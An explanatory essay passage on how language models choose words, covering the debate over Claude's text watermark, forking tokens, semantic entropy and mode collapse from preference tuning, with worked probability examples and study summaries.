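| "Yes" at 60% or "no" at 40% | Yes | Opposite | Almost always |
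| A variable's name in a program | Yes | To the computer | A programmer might |

A close split in probability between two words doesn't necessarily mean the choice is neutral, and yes-or-no questions are the clearest example. When a model splits its probability 60/40 between "yes" and "no", the effective number of options is 1.96, almost the maximum of 2. But the answers are opposites and the person who asked wants the correct one, so the split reflects only the model's uncertainty.

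The medical phrases mean different things, though they look like synonyms. A patient in respiratory failure can still be breathing hard, but the lungs no longer take in enough oxygen or remove enough carbon dioxide. A patient who has stopped breathing needs help within minutes. A nurse following instructions would notice the difference, but a reader who wants a rough idea of how a poison kills may not.

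A program usually runs the same whether a variable is called "total" or "amount", but in Python a variable named "sum" hides a built-in function, and a later line that calls the function will fail. *A Tale of Two Temperatures* (2026), which studies models that can fill in a text out of order, formalizes the idea of a consequential choice with a function that maps each string to an outcome, such as the answer to a mathematics problem or a program's output on a fixed set of tests. Whether a choice is neutral therefore depends on which outcome one cares about. The names "total" and "amount" are equivalent if the outcome is the program's output on the tests, but they might not be if it is how easily a colleague could follow the code.

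Two words can also be interchangeable when one of them is unlikely. Anthropic gives "nubilous", an obscure synonym for "overcast", as an example of a word that Claude would almost never write. A reader who doesn't mind what a heroine is called wouldn't mind "Ingeborg", even if the model assigns that name a probability of one in 100,000.

Readers can react differently to two descriptions of the same facts. In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981), Tversky and Kahneman asked people to choose between two programs against a disease that would otherwise kill 600. One program had a guaranteed result, and the other was a gamble with the same expected number of survivors. The guaranteed program was chosen by 72% of people when its result was described as "200 people will be saved" and by 22% when it was described as "400 people will die". Klein and colleagues repeated the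 experiment in 36 samples with more than 6,000 participants for a 2014 replication project and found the same effect at about half the original size.

Mandel (2014), in *Do Framing Effects Reveal Irrational Choice?*, objected that most readers take "200 people will be saved" to mean at least 200, and that the framing effect vanished when the wording made the numbers exact. On that account, "200 people will be saved" and "400 people will die" don't quite mean the same thing to readers. Either way, a language model describing the program could choose the frame with a single token, by starting the sentence with "200" or "400".

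### Whether exact synonyms exist

John Gruber, the best-known critic of the watermark, starts from the claim that no two synonyms have exactly the same meaning. The philosopher Nelson Goodman defended this claim in *On Likeness of Meaning* (1949). Neither "unicorn" nor "centaur" applies to anything that exists, so the two words apply to the same things, yet a unicorn picture is not a centaur picture. Goodman counted what such compounds apply to as part of a word's meaning, and showed that any two words differ in at least one compound. For example, the phrase "an overcast sky that is not a grey sky" is an overcast-sky description but not a grey-sky description.

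This proves Gruber's claim but adds little support to the rest of the argument, because it applies to every pair of words in the dictionary, including pairs no reader would compare. Goodman concluded that when people call two words synonymous, they mean that the words are alike enough for the purpose at hand.

Quine's *Two Dogmas of Empiricism* (1951) considered whether two expressions are synonyms if one can replace the other without making a true sentence false. "Bachelor" and "unmarried man" fail this test in the sentence "'Bachelor' has fewer than ten letters". If the test covers only plain statements of fact, it becomes too easy to pass. "Creature with a heart" and "creature with kidneys" apply to the same animals, so swapping them never changes whether such a statement is true, but nobody would call them synonyms. For an actual text, it is more useful to ask only whether one word can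 replace another in that particular context. "Grey" can replace "overcast" in a sentence about the sky, but "overcast" can't describe a suit.

According to the principle of contrast, which the linguist Eve Clark set out in 1987, people assume that different words have different meanings, though the difference may only be in tone or formality. A reader who sees "respiratory failure" in one sentence and "cessation of breathing" in the next will therefore suspect that the writer means two things.

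The critics are most persuasive about tone. In Daring Fireball's *Follow-Up Thoughts on Watermarking Schemes for AI-Generated Text*, Gruber quotes a 1977 interview in which Jorge Luis Borges said that "Holy Ghost" and "Holy Spirit" would have entirely different effects in a poem. Gruber's own example is "He leaped at the chance" and "He jumped at the opportunity". Kirk McElhearn, a former translator whom Gruber also quotes, points out that both become "Il a sauté sur l'occasion" in French, so translation loses a real difference that English readers notice.

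### The argument against the watermark

Gruber made the full case in Daring Fireball's *Anthropic’s ‘Watermark’ Text Adulteration in Claude Is a Perversion of Writing*. It has four steps:

1. No two synonyms are exactly alike, so every choice of words makes some difference.
2. At each point the model has a best word, the one it scores highest.
3. The watermark sometimes puts another word in its place.
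4. The text must therefore be worse "by definition", unless the model's scores are wrong.

Google illustrated its SynthID watermark with the phrase "My favorite tropical fruits are mango and", where "bananas" is more likely to come next than "airplanes". Gruber asked about "pineapple" instead, and argued that the only good reason to choose "bananas" is that it fits the meaning and tone better than the other fruits. With a watermark, a reader can't tell whether a word is there because it fits or because a secret key made it more likely.

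Gruber was describing a scheme with green and red lists, and the conclusion is at least plausible for that type of watermark. If "overcast" is the better word, a boost of 2 for whichever word is green cuts the average probability of "overcast" from 80% to 66%. The misunderstanding was not careless, because Google publicly says that SynthID "adjusts these probability scores" without explaining that the adjustments cancel out over many keys.

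Other critics made a stronger case that doesn't depend on green lists. 404 Media's *Anthropic’s Text Watermarking Proves AI Companies Do Not Care at All* quotes the journalism academic Jeff Jarvis, who wrote that Anthropic "declares words fungible, language random, choice meaningless". The article takes the two medical phrases from a pair of answers, one watermarked and one not, that Google's researchers published as examples. It accepts that people saw no difference in quality between such answers, but objects that the judges were chatbot users rather than people who care about prose.

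Anthropic writes that code often has to be exact, and Gruber thinks good prose is just as exact. He adds that damage to prose could go unnoticed because a human reader makes sense of a sloppy sentence and moves on, whereas sloppy code fails to run. The full complaint is that small differences between words carry meaning, that nobody has asked the readers most able to see them, and that a company shouldn't make such choices for its own purposes.

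### Where the argument fails

The replies all start from the fact that the model was already choosing words at random. Goedecke, a software engineer, gives the simplest version in *AI text watermarking is not a big deal*. If a model prefers "overcast" to "grey" by 80% to 20%, readers get "grey" 20% of the time with or without the watermark. The AI blogger Zvi Mowshowitz grants that Gruber's intuition would be right about a model that always gave the same output, since any mark would have to replace that output with another. Aaronson had made the similar point that there is no original text for the watermark to spoil.

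Suppose two copies of a model write the weather sentence, one with ordinary random draws and one with a distortion-free watermark, and the draws are unrelated. They write the same word 68% of the time. In 16% of cases the ordinary copy writes "overcast" and the watermarked copy writes "grey", and in another 16% the reverse happens. The watermark does sometimes replace the better word with the worse one, as Gruber says, but it replaces the worse word with the better one just as often.

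The two figures must match even if the draws are related. Each copy writes "overcast" 80% of the time, and this includes the cases in which both copies write it. Removing those shared cases leaves the same percentage for each copy, which is how often it writes "overcast" while the other writes "grey".

Gruber's argument thus assumes, without saying so, that the reader would always get the model's top word if there were no watermark. This is true only of greedy decoding, which makes no random draws for a distortion-free watermark to use.

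Daniel Jalkut gives a looser version of the reply in Bitsplitting's *AI Can't Adulterate its Own Writing*. He reasons that since there is no "one true token" and all the candidates are acceptable, pushing the model from one to another is as likely to improve the text as to harm it. That doesn't follow. A green list also pushes the model between candidates, and on average it favors the less likely word. If less likely words tend to be worse, it does more harm than good. Gains and losses balance when the odds stay the same, even if some candidates are terrible.

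In the follow-up essay, Gruber said he already knew that sampling is random. He compared greedy decoding to removing all the noise from a photograph, which makes the picture worse even though each speck of noise is an error. But he argued that ordinary randomness is meant to improve the prose, while the watermark's randomness serves another purpose and so must reduce its quality. However, the purpose of a random draw doesn't affect its odds, as Anthropic had illustrated with its comparison to the digits of pi.

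Examples can't settle whether the watermark harms the text, because two unwatermarked answers to the same prompt also differ in wording. Gruber thought that if the watermark really did no harm, its makers would show examples to prove it. The medical phrases, "respiratory failure" in one answer and "cessation of breathing" in the other, don't settle the question either, because two unwatermarked draws could have produced the same pair.

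Gruber's complaint is partly valid. If "overcast" is the right word, readers are badly served when they get "grey" one time in five. Removing the watermark wouldn't help, but a model that gave "overcast" a higher probability would, as would a second pass that compares drafts and revises them. The writer at 404 Media came to a similar view partway through the article and concluded that the real objection was to AI text in general.

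Gruber also objects to a hidden mark that only the company can check, even if the mark doesn't affect the text's quality. This objection is about consent and control, so a proof about probabilities can't resolve it.

### Why "low-stakes choices" claims too much

Anthropic's explanation is partly to blame for the dispute. It describes the watermark as using "low-stakes choices", in which either word would be equally good. Other explainers repeated the idea. Monash Lens' *It’s not cheating, it’s quiet efficiency* describes "stocky" and "sturdy" as equally good words for a wombat. Blopig's *Claude now watermarks its text* correctly states that a watermark can hide only in "freedom the model already has", but assumes that readers wouldn't notice which word the model used.

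The watermarking method doesn't account for how much a choice matters, so the sampler treats a 60/40 choice between "yes" and "no" like a 60/40 choice between "stocky" and "sturdy". Under Gumbel-max sampling, the yes-or-no answer adds an average of 0.49 more to the detector's score than an unmarked token does, while the choice between "overcast" and "grey" adds 0.38 more. The yes-or-no answer adds more because the model is less certain of it.

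Anthropic didn't need the claim about stakes, because the odds stay the same no matter how much depends on the answer. Anthropic defended the watermark by saying the words are nearly interchangeable, a claim about synonyms that any careful writer can attack.

Mowshowitz complains that critics take "there are two possible continuations" to imply that both have the same meaning. The complaint is fair as an account of the mathematics. But Anthropic did write that the meaning is "largely the same" with either word, so the critics were responding to what the company had said.

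The stakes also matter in practice, because with a shared key, everyone who asks the same short question may get the same wrong answer.

### Tokens that decide where a text goes

Experiments can show how many of a model's open choices are important. In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) looked for forking tokens, single tokens where drawing a likely alternative would lead to a very different outcome. They had GPT-3.5 write an answer by greedy decoding. At each token, they substituted every alternative with a probability of at least 5%, had the model continue from each one 30 times, and recorded the final answers. They then used a statistical test to look for points where the odds of the final answers changed abruptly. The procedure used about a million tokens per answer, so they tested only 30 prompts for each of seven tasks.

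The test found at least one abrupt change in 63% of answers to a puzzle about joining the last letters of names, 43% of answers to multiple-choice questions on many subjects, and 27% of answers to grade-school word problems. It found none in a simple task about coin flips. It found one in only 7% of stories, but the model had to finish each story with one of two given endings, and the test tracked only the ending, so it missed changes of mood or plot that led to the same one.

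Some forks were easy to understand. In one question, the correct actress, Robin Tunney, was the most likely answer until the model wrote "Mia" where it first had to name someone. After that, nearly every continuation ended with Mia Sara, the wrong answer. Other forks looked trivial. In one word problem, the most likely final answer depended on whether the model opened a parenthesis or wrote "by".

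The model's most probable word is not always the best one, as a physics question from the same study shows. The model had written an equation that works out to 8.9, the correct answer. For the first digit of the result, it gave "9" a probability of 54% and "8" a probability of 29%. With greedy decoding, the model wrote "9", continued to 9.8, and got the question wrong. Random sampling could have picked "8" and led to the correct answer.

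The early results made text generation look more erratic than it probably is. With only 30 continuations, an estimate near 50% has a standard error of about 9 percentage points, so some of the apparent jumps are noise. In *Forking Fast*, Bigelow, Zur and colleagues (2026) repeated the analysis with at least 200 continuations at each point, using two 8-billion-parameter models and 100 multiple-choice questions. The odds of the final answers now changed smoothly along most of the text and sharply at only a few points. For these short questions, most open choices had little effect on the answer, though a few had a large effect. It isn't known whether the same holds for larger models or for essays and stories.

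A token's appearance also doesn't reveal whether it matters, even when it looks as neutral as a comma. *The Direction of Ignorance* (2026) gives three word problems that a small Llama model got wrong after writing a common token (a comma, a period, or the word "The"). In one of them, the model wrote a comma after "There are 4 friends" and then left out the person whose birthday it was. When the researchers reduced the model's tendency toward frequent tokens, it wrote "invited" instead of the comma, included the birthday host, and reached the right answer. The better word had already been its second or third choice. These examples were hand-picked and don't prove that the one token caused the error.

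In *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) measured how uncertain Qwen3-8B was about each of more than a million tokens in its reasoning on competition mathematics problems. More than half of the tokens had an entropy below 0.01 nats, meaning that the model was practically certain. Only 20% had an entropy above 0.672, almost exactly the entropy of a 60/40 choice. The weather word, at 0.50, would not be in that group. The least certain tokens included "however", "unless", "suppose" and "because", which often begin a new step in the reasoning. The most certain were mainly word endings and pieces of code or formulas.

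Wang and colleagues then changed the temperature for the two groups separately. Lowering it only at the uncertain tokens hurt accuracy much more than lowering it only at the others. Raising it at the other tokens could turn the output into nonsense, while raising it at the uncertain ones did far less harm. Variety at those few uncertain tokens was useful because it let the model try different lines of reasoning.

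High entropy alone doesn't identify a fork, however. An even split between "company" and "firm" has an entropy of 0.69, above the cutoff, but the choice may not affect the rest of the text. Continuing the text from each alternative, as Bigelow and colleagues did, is a better test because it measures the effect of the choice on what follows.

A watermark that works through the random draw acts most strongly where the model is uncertain about the next token. In reasoning, these tokens include words that determine the direction of the argument, so the watermark can't be confined to harmless choices.

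### Counting meanings instead of wordings

Another line of research measures how much of a model's uncertainty is about meaning. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) sample about ten answers to a question and group two answers together if each entails the other, meaning that if either is true, the other must be too. They then calculate entropy from the total probability of each group instead of the probability of each wording, and call the result semantic entropy.

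Suppose that of ten answers about the capital of France, five are "Paris", three are "It's Paris" and two are "France's capital Paris". If each wording is counted separately, the answers have an entropy of 1.03 nats and the effective number of wordings is 2.8. But all ten answers mean the same thing, so they form one group and their semantic entropy is zero. A model asked what the cancer drug sotorasib targets sometimes answered KRAS G12C, which is correct, and sometimes KRAS G12D. Those answers differ by one letter but fall into separate groups because they name different targets.

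Farquhar and colleagues call an error a confabulation if it is arbitrary, meaning that a different random seed could have produced another answer. They tested how well entropy predicts wrong answers across 30 combinations of models and tasks. They scored each entropy measure by the chance that it is higher for a wrong answer than for a right one, so guessing would score 0.5. Semantic entropy scored 0.790, compared with 0.691 for an entropy based on the probabilities of the wording. Counting differences in phrasing mostly made the predictions worse, which suggests that many of a model's open choices don't affect the facts, although the errors that semantic entropy detected show that some do.

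Whether two answers belong in the same group depends on context. A model asked when a British television service launched sometimes answered October 1, 1998 and sometimes just 1998. The full date entails the year but the year doesn't entail the full date, so the method put the two answers in different groups and wrongly flagged the answer as doubtful, even though both are equally good for most people who ask that question.

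Entailment also doesn't capture the differences in wording that Gruber and Borges care about. An entailment test would normally treat "He leaped at the chance" and "He jumped at the opportunity" as having the same meaning, and likewise "Holy Ghost" and "Holy Spirit". Low semantic entropy can show that a model's answers agree on the facts, but not that their wording is equally good.

### Whether a random word can express a choice

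In *LLMs aren't writing*, a reply to Gruber, Moren agrees that readers learn different things from "leaped at the chance" and "jumped at the opportunity", either about the person described or about the writer. But Moren argues that the phrase reveals nothing about the writer in a chatbot's answer, because there is no writer. Moren also asks why, if one word were correct, the model wouldn't choose it every time.

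The physics question answers this last point, because the digit 8 was correct even though the model gave it a probability of 29%. Whether a word is right depends on the text and its purpose, and an unreliable process can fail to choose the right one. Gruber similarly replies that he reads chatbot answers every day and wants them to be clear and pleasant, whether or not there is a mind behind them. A reader can judge the tone of a sentence without knowing how it was produced.

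The writer at 404 Media explains that a person asked about a word could at least describe what they were going for, and might trace it to an inside joke or a third-grade teacher's favorite expression. When a model picks between "grey" and "overcast" using a random number, there is no such explanation for the result, though training explains why the word wasn't "sugary" by making that word very unlikely. The process is like a writer using their judgment to narrow a sentence down to two words and then flipping a coin, so the final word doesn't express a choice between the two.

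The text that follows an accidental word can make it look deliberate. Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues imagine a story that begins "Billy woke up in a". A person who says "hole" when they mean "hotel" will correct the mistake, but a language model may continue with a story about a hole. Clark's principle predicts that readers will assume the word was chosen for a reason, and because the rest of the story fits "hole", they will easily find one.

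They suggest that people usually plan what they mean before they speak and that language models usually don't, though hidden reasoning before an answer might change that. They also point out that people improvise. Someone making up a bedtime story one sentence at a time may let an accidental word determine the plot, and few would deny that the story is that person's own.

A person can also take responsibility for a word that someone or something else supplied. According to Crooked Timber's *The text is not the product*, a good text conveys a sense of its writer "standing by the words". If an editor reads a chatbot's draft, considers "overcast" and decides to keep "grey", the word is now the editor's choice, whether the random number used to select it came from a secret key or an ordinary generator.

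## How preference tuning narrows what a model says

Preference tuning changes the model itself, unlike temperature settings and watermarks, and can lead it to repeat the same answer. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which five requests for a joke about coffee all produce the same joke, in which the coffee files a police report because it "got mugged". This is called mode collapse, after the mode, the most likely value of a distribution.

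Developers begin with a base model, which has only learned to predict text. They usually apply supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate example answers. Preference tuning comes after that. In its standard form, raters compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, a reward model learns to predict which answer they prefer, and the language model is trained to earn high rewards.

### What the training aims for

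If reward were the only goal, the ideal model would give the highest-scoring answer every time. Developers therefore usually subtract a penalty for moving away from a reference model, typically the model as it was before this step. Let p_ref(y) be the probability that the reference model gives the whole answer y, p(y) the probability under the model in training, and r(y) the reward. Training tries to maximize

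J(p) = Σ p(y) r(y) − β Σ p(y) ln(p(y) / p_ref(y))

The first sum is the average reward. The second is the KL divergence, which is zero when the two models agree and grows as they move apart. The number β sets the weight of the penalty. The best possible model is

p*(y) = p_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. RLHF Book's *Lecture 10* calls this the reward-tilted reference, because it takes the reference model's probabilities and tilts them toward answers with high rewards.

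To see why this is the optimum, solve the formula for the reward, which gives r(y) = β ln(p*(y)/p_ref(y)) + β ln Z. Substituting this into J produces an identity that appears in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026):

J(p) = β ln Z − β Σ p(y) ln(p(y) / p*(y))

The first term is the same for every p. The sum is the KL divergence between p and p*, which is never negative and equals zero only when p = p*. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a popular alternative to reinforcement learning, is derived from the same optimum but trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model.

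### How small differences in reward become large ones in probability

Z cancels out when one compares two answers, a and b:

p*(a)/p*(b) = p_ref(a)/p_ref(b) × exp((r(a) − r(b))/β)

*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) uses this ratio to explain the loss of variety. A linear difference in reward becomes an exponential difference in probability, and a small β makes the difference in probability very large.

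Reward models normally use a scale on which exp(r(a) − r(b)) equals the odds that a rater prefers a to b. If the reference model gives both answers the same probability, the tuned model's odds are therefore the raters' odds raised to the power 1/β. The table shows how often the optimal model would give the more popular of two such answers:

| β | 51% of raters prefer it | 60% of raters prefer it |
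|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 60% |
| 0.1 | 60% | 98% |
| 0.01 | 98% | Almost 100% |

At β = 1, the model gives each answer as often as raters prefer it. At β = 0.1, a 60/40 split among raters becomes 98/2 in the model's answers, and at β = 0.01, a nearly even split does too.

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the collapse to the reward term and treats the KL penalty as a counterweight that needs careful tuning. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the penalty prevents complete collapse, because every answer the reference model could give keeps a probability above zero. That probability can still be negligible. With β = 0.01 and a 60/40 split, the less popular answer would appear about twice in a billion billion tries.

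The KL penalty also depends on the order in which it compares the two models. GX-Chen and colleagues argue that in either order, the optimum tends to concentrate on one kind of high-reward answer when β is low and all correct answers earn equal rewards. Their finding contradicts many researchers' expectation that swapping the models would preserve more variety.

### What happens between equally good answers

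When two answers get the same reward, the exponential factor is 1 and tuning doesn't change their relative odds. If the reference model splits 80/20 between them, so does the optimal tuned model. Total variety can still fall sharply because low-reward answers disappear.

Suppose a model solves a problem by one method 40% of the time and by another 10% of the time. The other half of the time, it makes one of ten equally likely mistakes. The effective number of answers is 8.1. If correct answers earn a reward of 1, mistakes earn 0, and β is small, tuning nearly eliminates the mistakes, and the two methods end up at 80% and 20%. The effective number falls to 1.65, although the first method is still four times as likely as the second.

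The formula also preserves the ratio between the two methods. If the reference model used them 99 to 1, the tuned model would too, whatever the value of β. GX-Chen and colleagues count this as a second cause of collapse, because a good but unusual answer stays as rare relative to its rival as it was before tuning.

### Typicality bias

Equally good answers keep their relative odds only if raters score them equally. Zhang, Yu and colleagues argue that raters don't, because people tend to like what is familiar and to judge text that is easy to process as truer and better. They call the resulting preference typicality bias, and they measure how typical a text is by its log-probability under a base model. If r_true is an answer's real quality and α is the strength of the bias, the reward is

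r(y) = r_true(y) + α ln p_ref(y)

Putting this reward into the formula for the optimum adds a factor of exp(α ln p_ref(y)/β), which equals p_ref(y) raised to the power α/β. The optimum is therefore proportional to

p_ref(y)^(1 + α/β) × exp(r_true(y)/β)

When two answers are equally good, the second factor cancels, so their relative probability depends only on the power. If α = β, the exponent is 2. Two whole answers with probabilities of 80% and 20% then end up at 94% and 6%, because even a slight preference for familiar text always favors the answer that was already more likely.

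Typicality bias sharpens the odds of whole answers, whereas lowering the temperature to 0.5 sharpens the odds of one token at a time. The two give the same result if a text consists of independent choices, but they can give opposite results if some openings allow more continuations than others. Suppose a model begins a joke with "Why" 60% of the time and completes it in one of ten equally likely ways. The other 40% of the time, it begins with "What" and always completes the joke in the same way.

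| | The "What" joke | All ten "Why" jokes together |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 40% | 60% |
| Token temperature of 0.5 | 31% | 69% |
| Exponent of 2 on whole jokes | 82% | 18% |

The lower temperature favors "Why" because it is the more likely first word, while the exponent favors the "What" joke because it is the most likely single joke, at 40% compared with 6% for each of the others. Raising the token temperature to 2 after such tuning would lower the "What" joke's probability to 68%, still far above the original 40%.

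### Evidence for the bias

Zhang, Yu and colleagues tested the idea on HelpSteer, a dataset of answers rated for correctness and overall helpfulness. In 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, the answer rated more helpful also tended to have the higher probability under a base model. The estimate of α was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 with GLM 4.5, each with a standard error of about 0.07. When the difference in typicality grew by one standard deviation, the odds that the more typical answer would get the higher rating rose by 42% to 47%.

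This is good evidence that raters favor typical answers, but it doesn't fully separate typicality from quality. Two equally correct answers can differ in clarity or completeness, and a clear answer may also be more predictable. A second test, with five base models and four preference datasets, is weaker. The models gave the preferred answer the higher probability in 51.6% to 61.7% of pairs, but the test didn't control for correctness or any other aspect of quality, and the preferences in one dataset came from GPT-4 rather than people.

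It is also unclear how much variety typicality bias removes. It could be a minor or major cause of mode collapse, depending on the penalty β. The estimates of α use the average log-probability per token, but the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer. For two answers of 200 tokens each, an estimate of 0.57 therefore corresponds to an α of about 0.003 in the formula. At β = 0.1, the exponent would be 1.03, which turns an 80/20 split into only 81/19. At β = 0.001, it would be 3.85, which turns the same split into 99.5/0.5.

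*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) points out that even a perfect estimate of what raters prefer would include their bias, so collecting more ratings wouldn't solve the problem.

### Early attempts to locate the loss

The formulas describe the goal of training, but a real training run may stop well short of it, so researchers have also measured variety after each stage. In an early experiment, Kirk and colleagues (2023) compared models that summarize text. Shypula and colleagues report that, in that experiment, reinforcement learning made the summaries less varied in both wording and meaning than supervised fine-tuning did.

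Later studies attributed the loss of diversity to different stages of post-training, according to *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026). *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (O'Mahony and colleagues, 2024) traced the loss in creative tasks to the reward step. A 2025 study of storytelling by Peeperkorn and colleagues found the steepest drop at DPO.

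In reasoning tasks, diversity dropped earlier, during supervised fine-tuning. *Assessing Diversity Collapse in Reasoning* (Dang and colleagues, 2025) found that this training made models more likely to solve a problem on the first try but less likely to solve it at least once in many tries. Reinforcement learning did not reverse the decline.

These studies used different tasks and training data, so their results may disagree for reasons other than the methods themselves. A training stage may look harmful in one study because its data were narrow, or harmless in another because an earlier stage had already removed most of the variety.

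### Three training paths from one base model

To separate these possibilities, Karouzos and colleagues used Olmo 3, a family of open models whose developers released a version after every stage of training. They tested 13 versions with 7 billion parameters, all from the same base model. The versions belong to three lineages:

- Think learned from about 2.3 million reasoning examples written by two other models, then went through DPO and reinforcement learning.
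- Instruct started from Think's fine-tuned version. It trained on about 2.2 million examples from a wider range of sources, then also went through DPO and reinforcement learning.
- RL-Zero skipped the first two stages and applied reinforcement learning directly to the base model.

For each prompt in 15 sets of tasks, from arithmetic to stories, the researchers drew 16 answers at a temperature of 0.6. They removed any reasoning text and measured the average distance between the embeddings of the final answers. The table gives the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's diversity:

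| Lineage | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93% |

Think lost most of its variety before it trained on any preferences. Instruct lost more at DPO, but supervised fine-tuning still accounted for over half of its total loss. The two lineages ended at almost the same level. (The paper's abstract describes Think as collapsing more overall, though on this measure it kept slightly more variety than Instruct.)

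Supervised fine-tuning can restore some variety. Instruct started from a model that had already lost 62% of the base model's diversity, and fine-tuning reduced the loss to 38%. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the recovery partly to the wider range of sources for the fine-tuning examples. Fine-tuning teaches a model to reproduce its examples, so examples from two closely related models leave it with a narrow range of answers.

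Other work supports the idea that the result depends on the data. Springer, Advani and colleagues, in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, found that supervised fine-tuning often reduces the variety of meaning in a model's output by pulling the model toward less varied examples, and that this effect is worse in larger models. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* reports that the output of fine-tuned models can also be more varied than the texts they are meant to imitate.

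A model's habit can come from a small, identifiable set of texts. According to *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026), Hamilton and Mimno traced one open model's tendency to write about lighthouses and characters named Elias to 3,053 stories in its tuning data.

DPO probably had only a small effect on Think because the preferred and rejected answers were both close to the model's usual answer by that stage, which left little variety to remove. Nobody has tested what DPO would have done to Think if it had come first, so the small effect doesn't show that DPO is harmless.

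The results for reinforcement learning also don't test the formula for the optimum, because the Olmo developers used no KL penalty at this stage. Without a penalty, any mixture of the highest-scoring answers is equally good in theory. On average, the stage made Think slightly more varied and Instruct slightly less. Instruct lost much more diversity on grade-school word problems, where the drop equaled 37% of the base model's diversity.

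RL-Zero kept nearly all of its diversity, but its versions solved only 50% to 61% of the word problems, compared with 93% for Think and 80% for Instruct. Diversity also depended on the kind of reward. The version rewarded for following instructions kept 99% of the base model's diversity on average, while the versions trained to write working programs kept 88%.

### Varied words and similar stories

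Tuning mainly reduced the diversity of meaning. Averaged over the tasks, the effective number of different answers among the 16 fell from about 3.4 in the base model to 1.8 in the final Think and Instruct models. A score for variety of wording stayed stable or rose, so someone who measured only wording could conclude that tuning had made some outputs far more diverse. For Think's stories, that score rose from 0.23 to 0.80 while the average distance in meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20.

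The final Think and Instruct models also wrote better stories, which an AI judge preferred to the base model's more than 97% of the time. RL-Zero's stories were about as varied as the base model's and no better, since the judge preferred them only about half the time.

Embeddings can miss some kinds of sameness in stories. *Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse* (2026) looked at how stories open and how their emotions rise and fall, and found that both narrowed even in models trained with methods meant to preserve diversity.

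Karouzos and colleagues tested whether Think's answers are uniform because writing out its reasoning leads the model to the same conclusion each time. When they made the Think models answer without any reasoning, accuracy fell by 8 to 32 points, depending on the task, but the answers became hardly any more varied, apart from a small gain for stories. The loss of variety therefore came mostly from how training had changed the model itself, not from its written reasoning.

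### Differences between simulated people

A model's answers can vary for different reasons than people's do. If a hundred people name the color they associate with a word, their answers may differ because each person is unsure, or because each has a settled but different association. A model that picks colors at random could imitate that spread without representing any differences between people.

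Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2024), in *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*, tested whether language models can simulate a group of distinct individuals. They used five pairs of small open models, comparing a model with preference tuning to one without it, or in one case to one with one fewer round. The models simulated 150 people, each of whom gave two colors for each of 199 words. If one simulated person's two colors for a word differ as much as colors from different people, the simulated people are not distinct individuals.

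Human participants scored 15.8 on the researchers' measure of individual differences. All the models scored much lower, and preference tuning lowered their scores by a further 0.5 on average. The comparison excluded two models that gave too many invalid answers.

In a second task, models judged which of two animals or politicians was more like a third. The researchers estimated the probability that a group held more than one concept of the same thing. Among people, it was 43% for animals and 69% for politicians. Preference tuning lowered the probability for models by about 8 percentage points on average, though the pair based on Google's Gemma was an exception. Unlike people, the models didn't disagree more about politicians than about animals. Murthy and colleagues speculate that developers make a special effort to tune what models say about politics.

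These results suggest that preference tuning worsens an existing weakness. Most of the gap between models and people in the color task was already present in the comparison models. However, most of those models had gone through supervised fine-tuning, so the study doesn't show how large the gap would be for a base model.

### How much of the lost variety was bad answers

A base model's answers differ partly because many of them are wrong. Karouzos and colleagues estimated how much this explains the loss of diversity after tuning by measuring diversity again among correct answers only. The share of the loss that remained was 83% on a test of following precise instructions, 57% to 64% on mathematics problems, and 38% and less than 10% on two sets of programming problems.

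The programming figures probably understate the narrowing, because the embedding model wasn't made for code, and measures designed for programs showed that Think's correct solutions had similar structures. Still, the objection that tuning mostly removes errors holds only for some tasks.

On the grade-school math word problems, the base model was right 56% of the time with a single answer. A vote among 16 answers added 24 points because the answers varied, but the base model still scored well below Think, which was right 93% of the time with a single answer. Voting added only 0.4 points for Think because its answers were nearly identical.

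If a checker can identify correct answers, a model that is less accurate on a single try can solve more problems when given several. On one set of programming problems, Think solved 87.7% in one try and Instruct solved 81.2%. With 16 tries per problem and only one success needed, Instruct solved 98.2% and Think solved 95.7%.

Narrowing does more harm when the most common answer is wrong. On questions designed to trigger common misconceptions, every model's majority answer was less accurate than a single answer, because the model kept repeating the misconception.

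Shypula and colleagues got a different ranking of models when they counted only distinct answers that passed a quality test. They compared versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 before and after each kind of tuning. By measures that ignore quality, preference-tuned models were less diverse than models with only supervised fine-tuning, by 1.9 standard deviations for programs and 2.4 for stories. When only answers that passed the quality test counted, the preference-tuned models were more diverse, by 0.8 standard deviations for programs and 1.5 for stories, and base models were the least diverse.

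For programs, the reversal occurred because preference-tuned models wrote more valid programs, even though they repeated themselves more among those programs. Suppose a model without preference tuning writes 32 programs, of which 10 run, and 9 of those do different things. A preference-tuned model also writes 32, of which 24 run, and 15 of those do different things. The preference-tuned model repeats itself more but still produces 15 different working programs instead of 9.

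The result for stories is less clear because it depends on how much weight quality gets. An AI judge rated the quality of each story and the similarity of each pair, both from 0 to 1. A pair's score is the product of the two quality ratings and the pair's dissimilarity. Two stories with a quality of 0.5 each and a dissimilarity of 0.8 score 0.20, while two with a quality of 0.8 each and a dissimilarity of 0.5 score 0.32. A model can therefore rise in this ranking by writing better stories, even if they are more alike.

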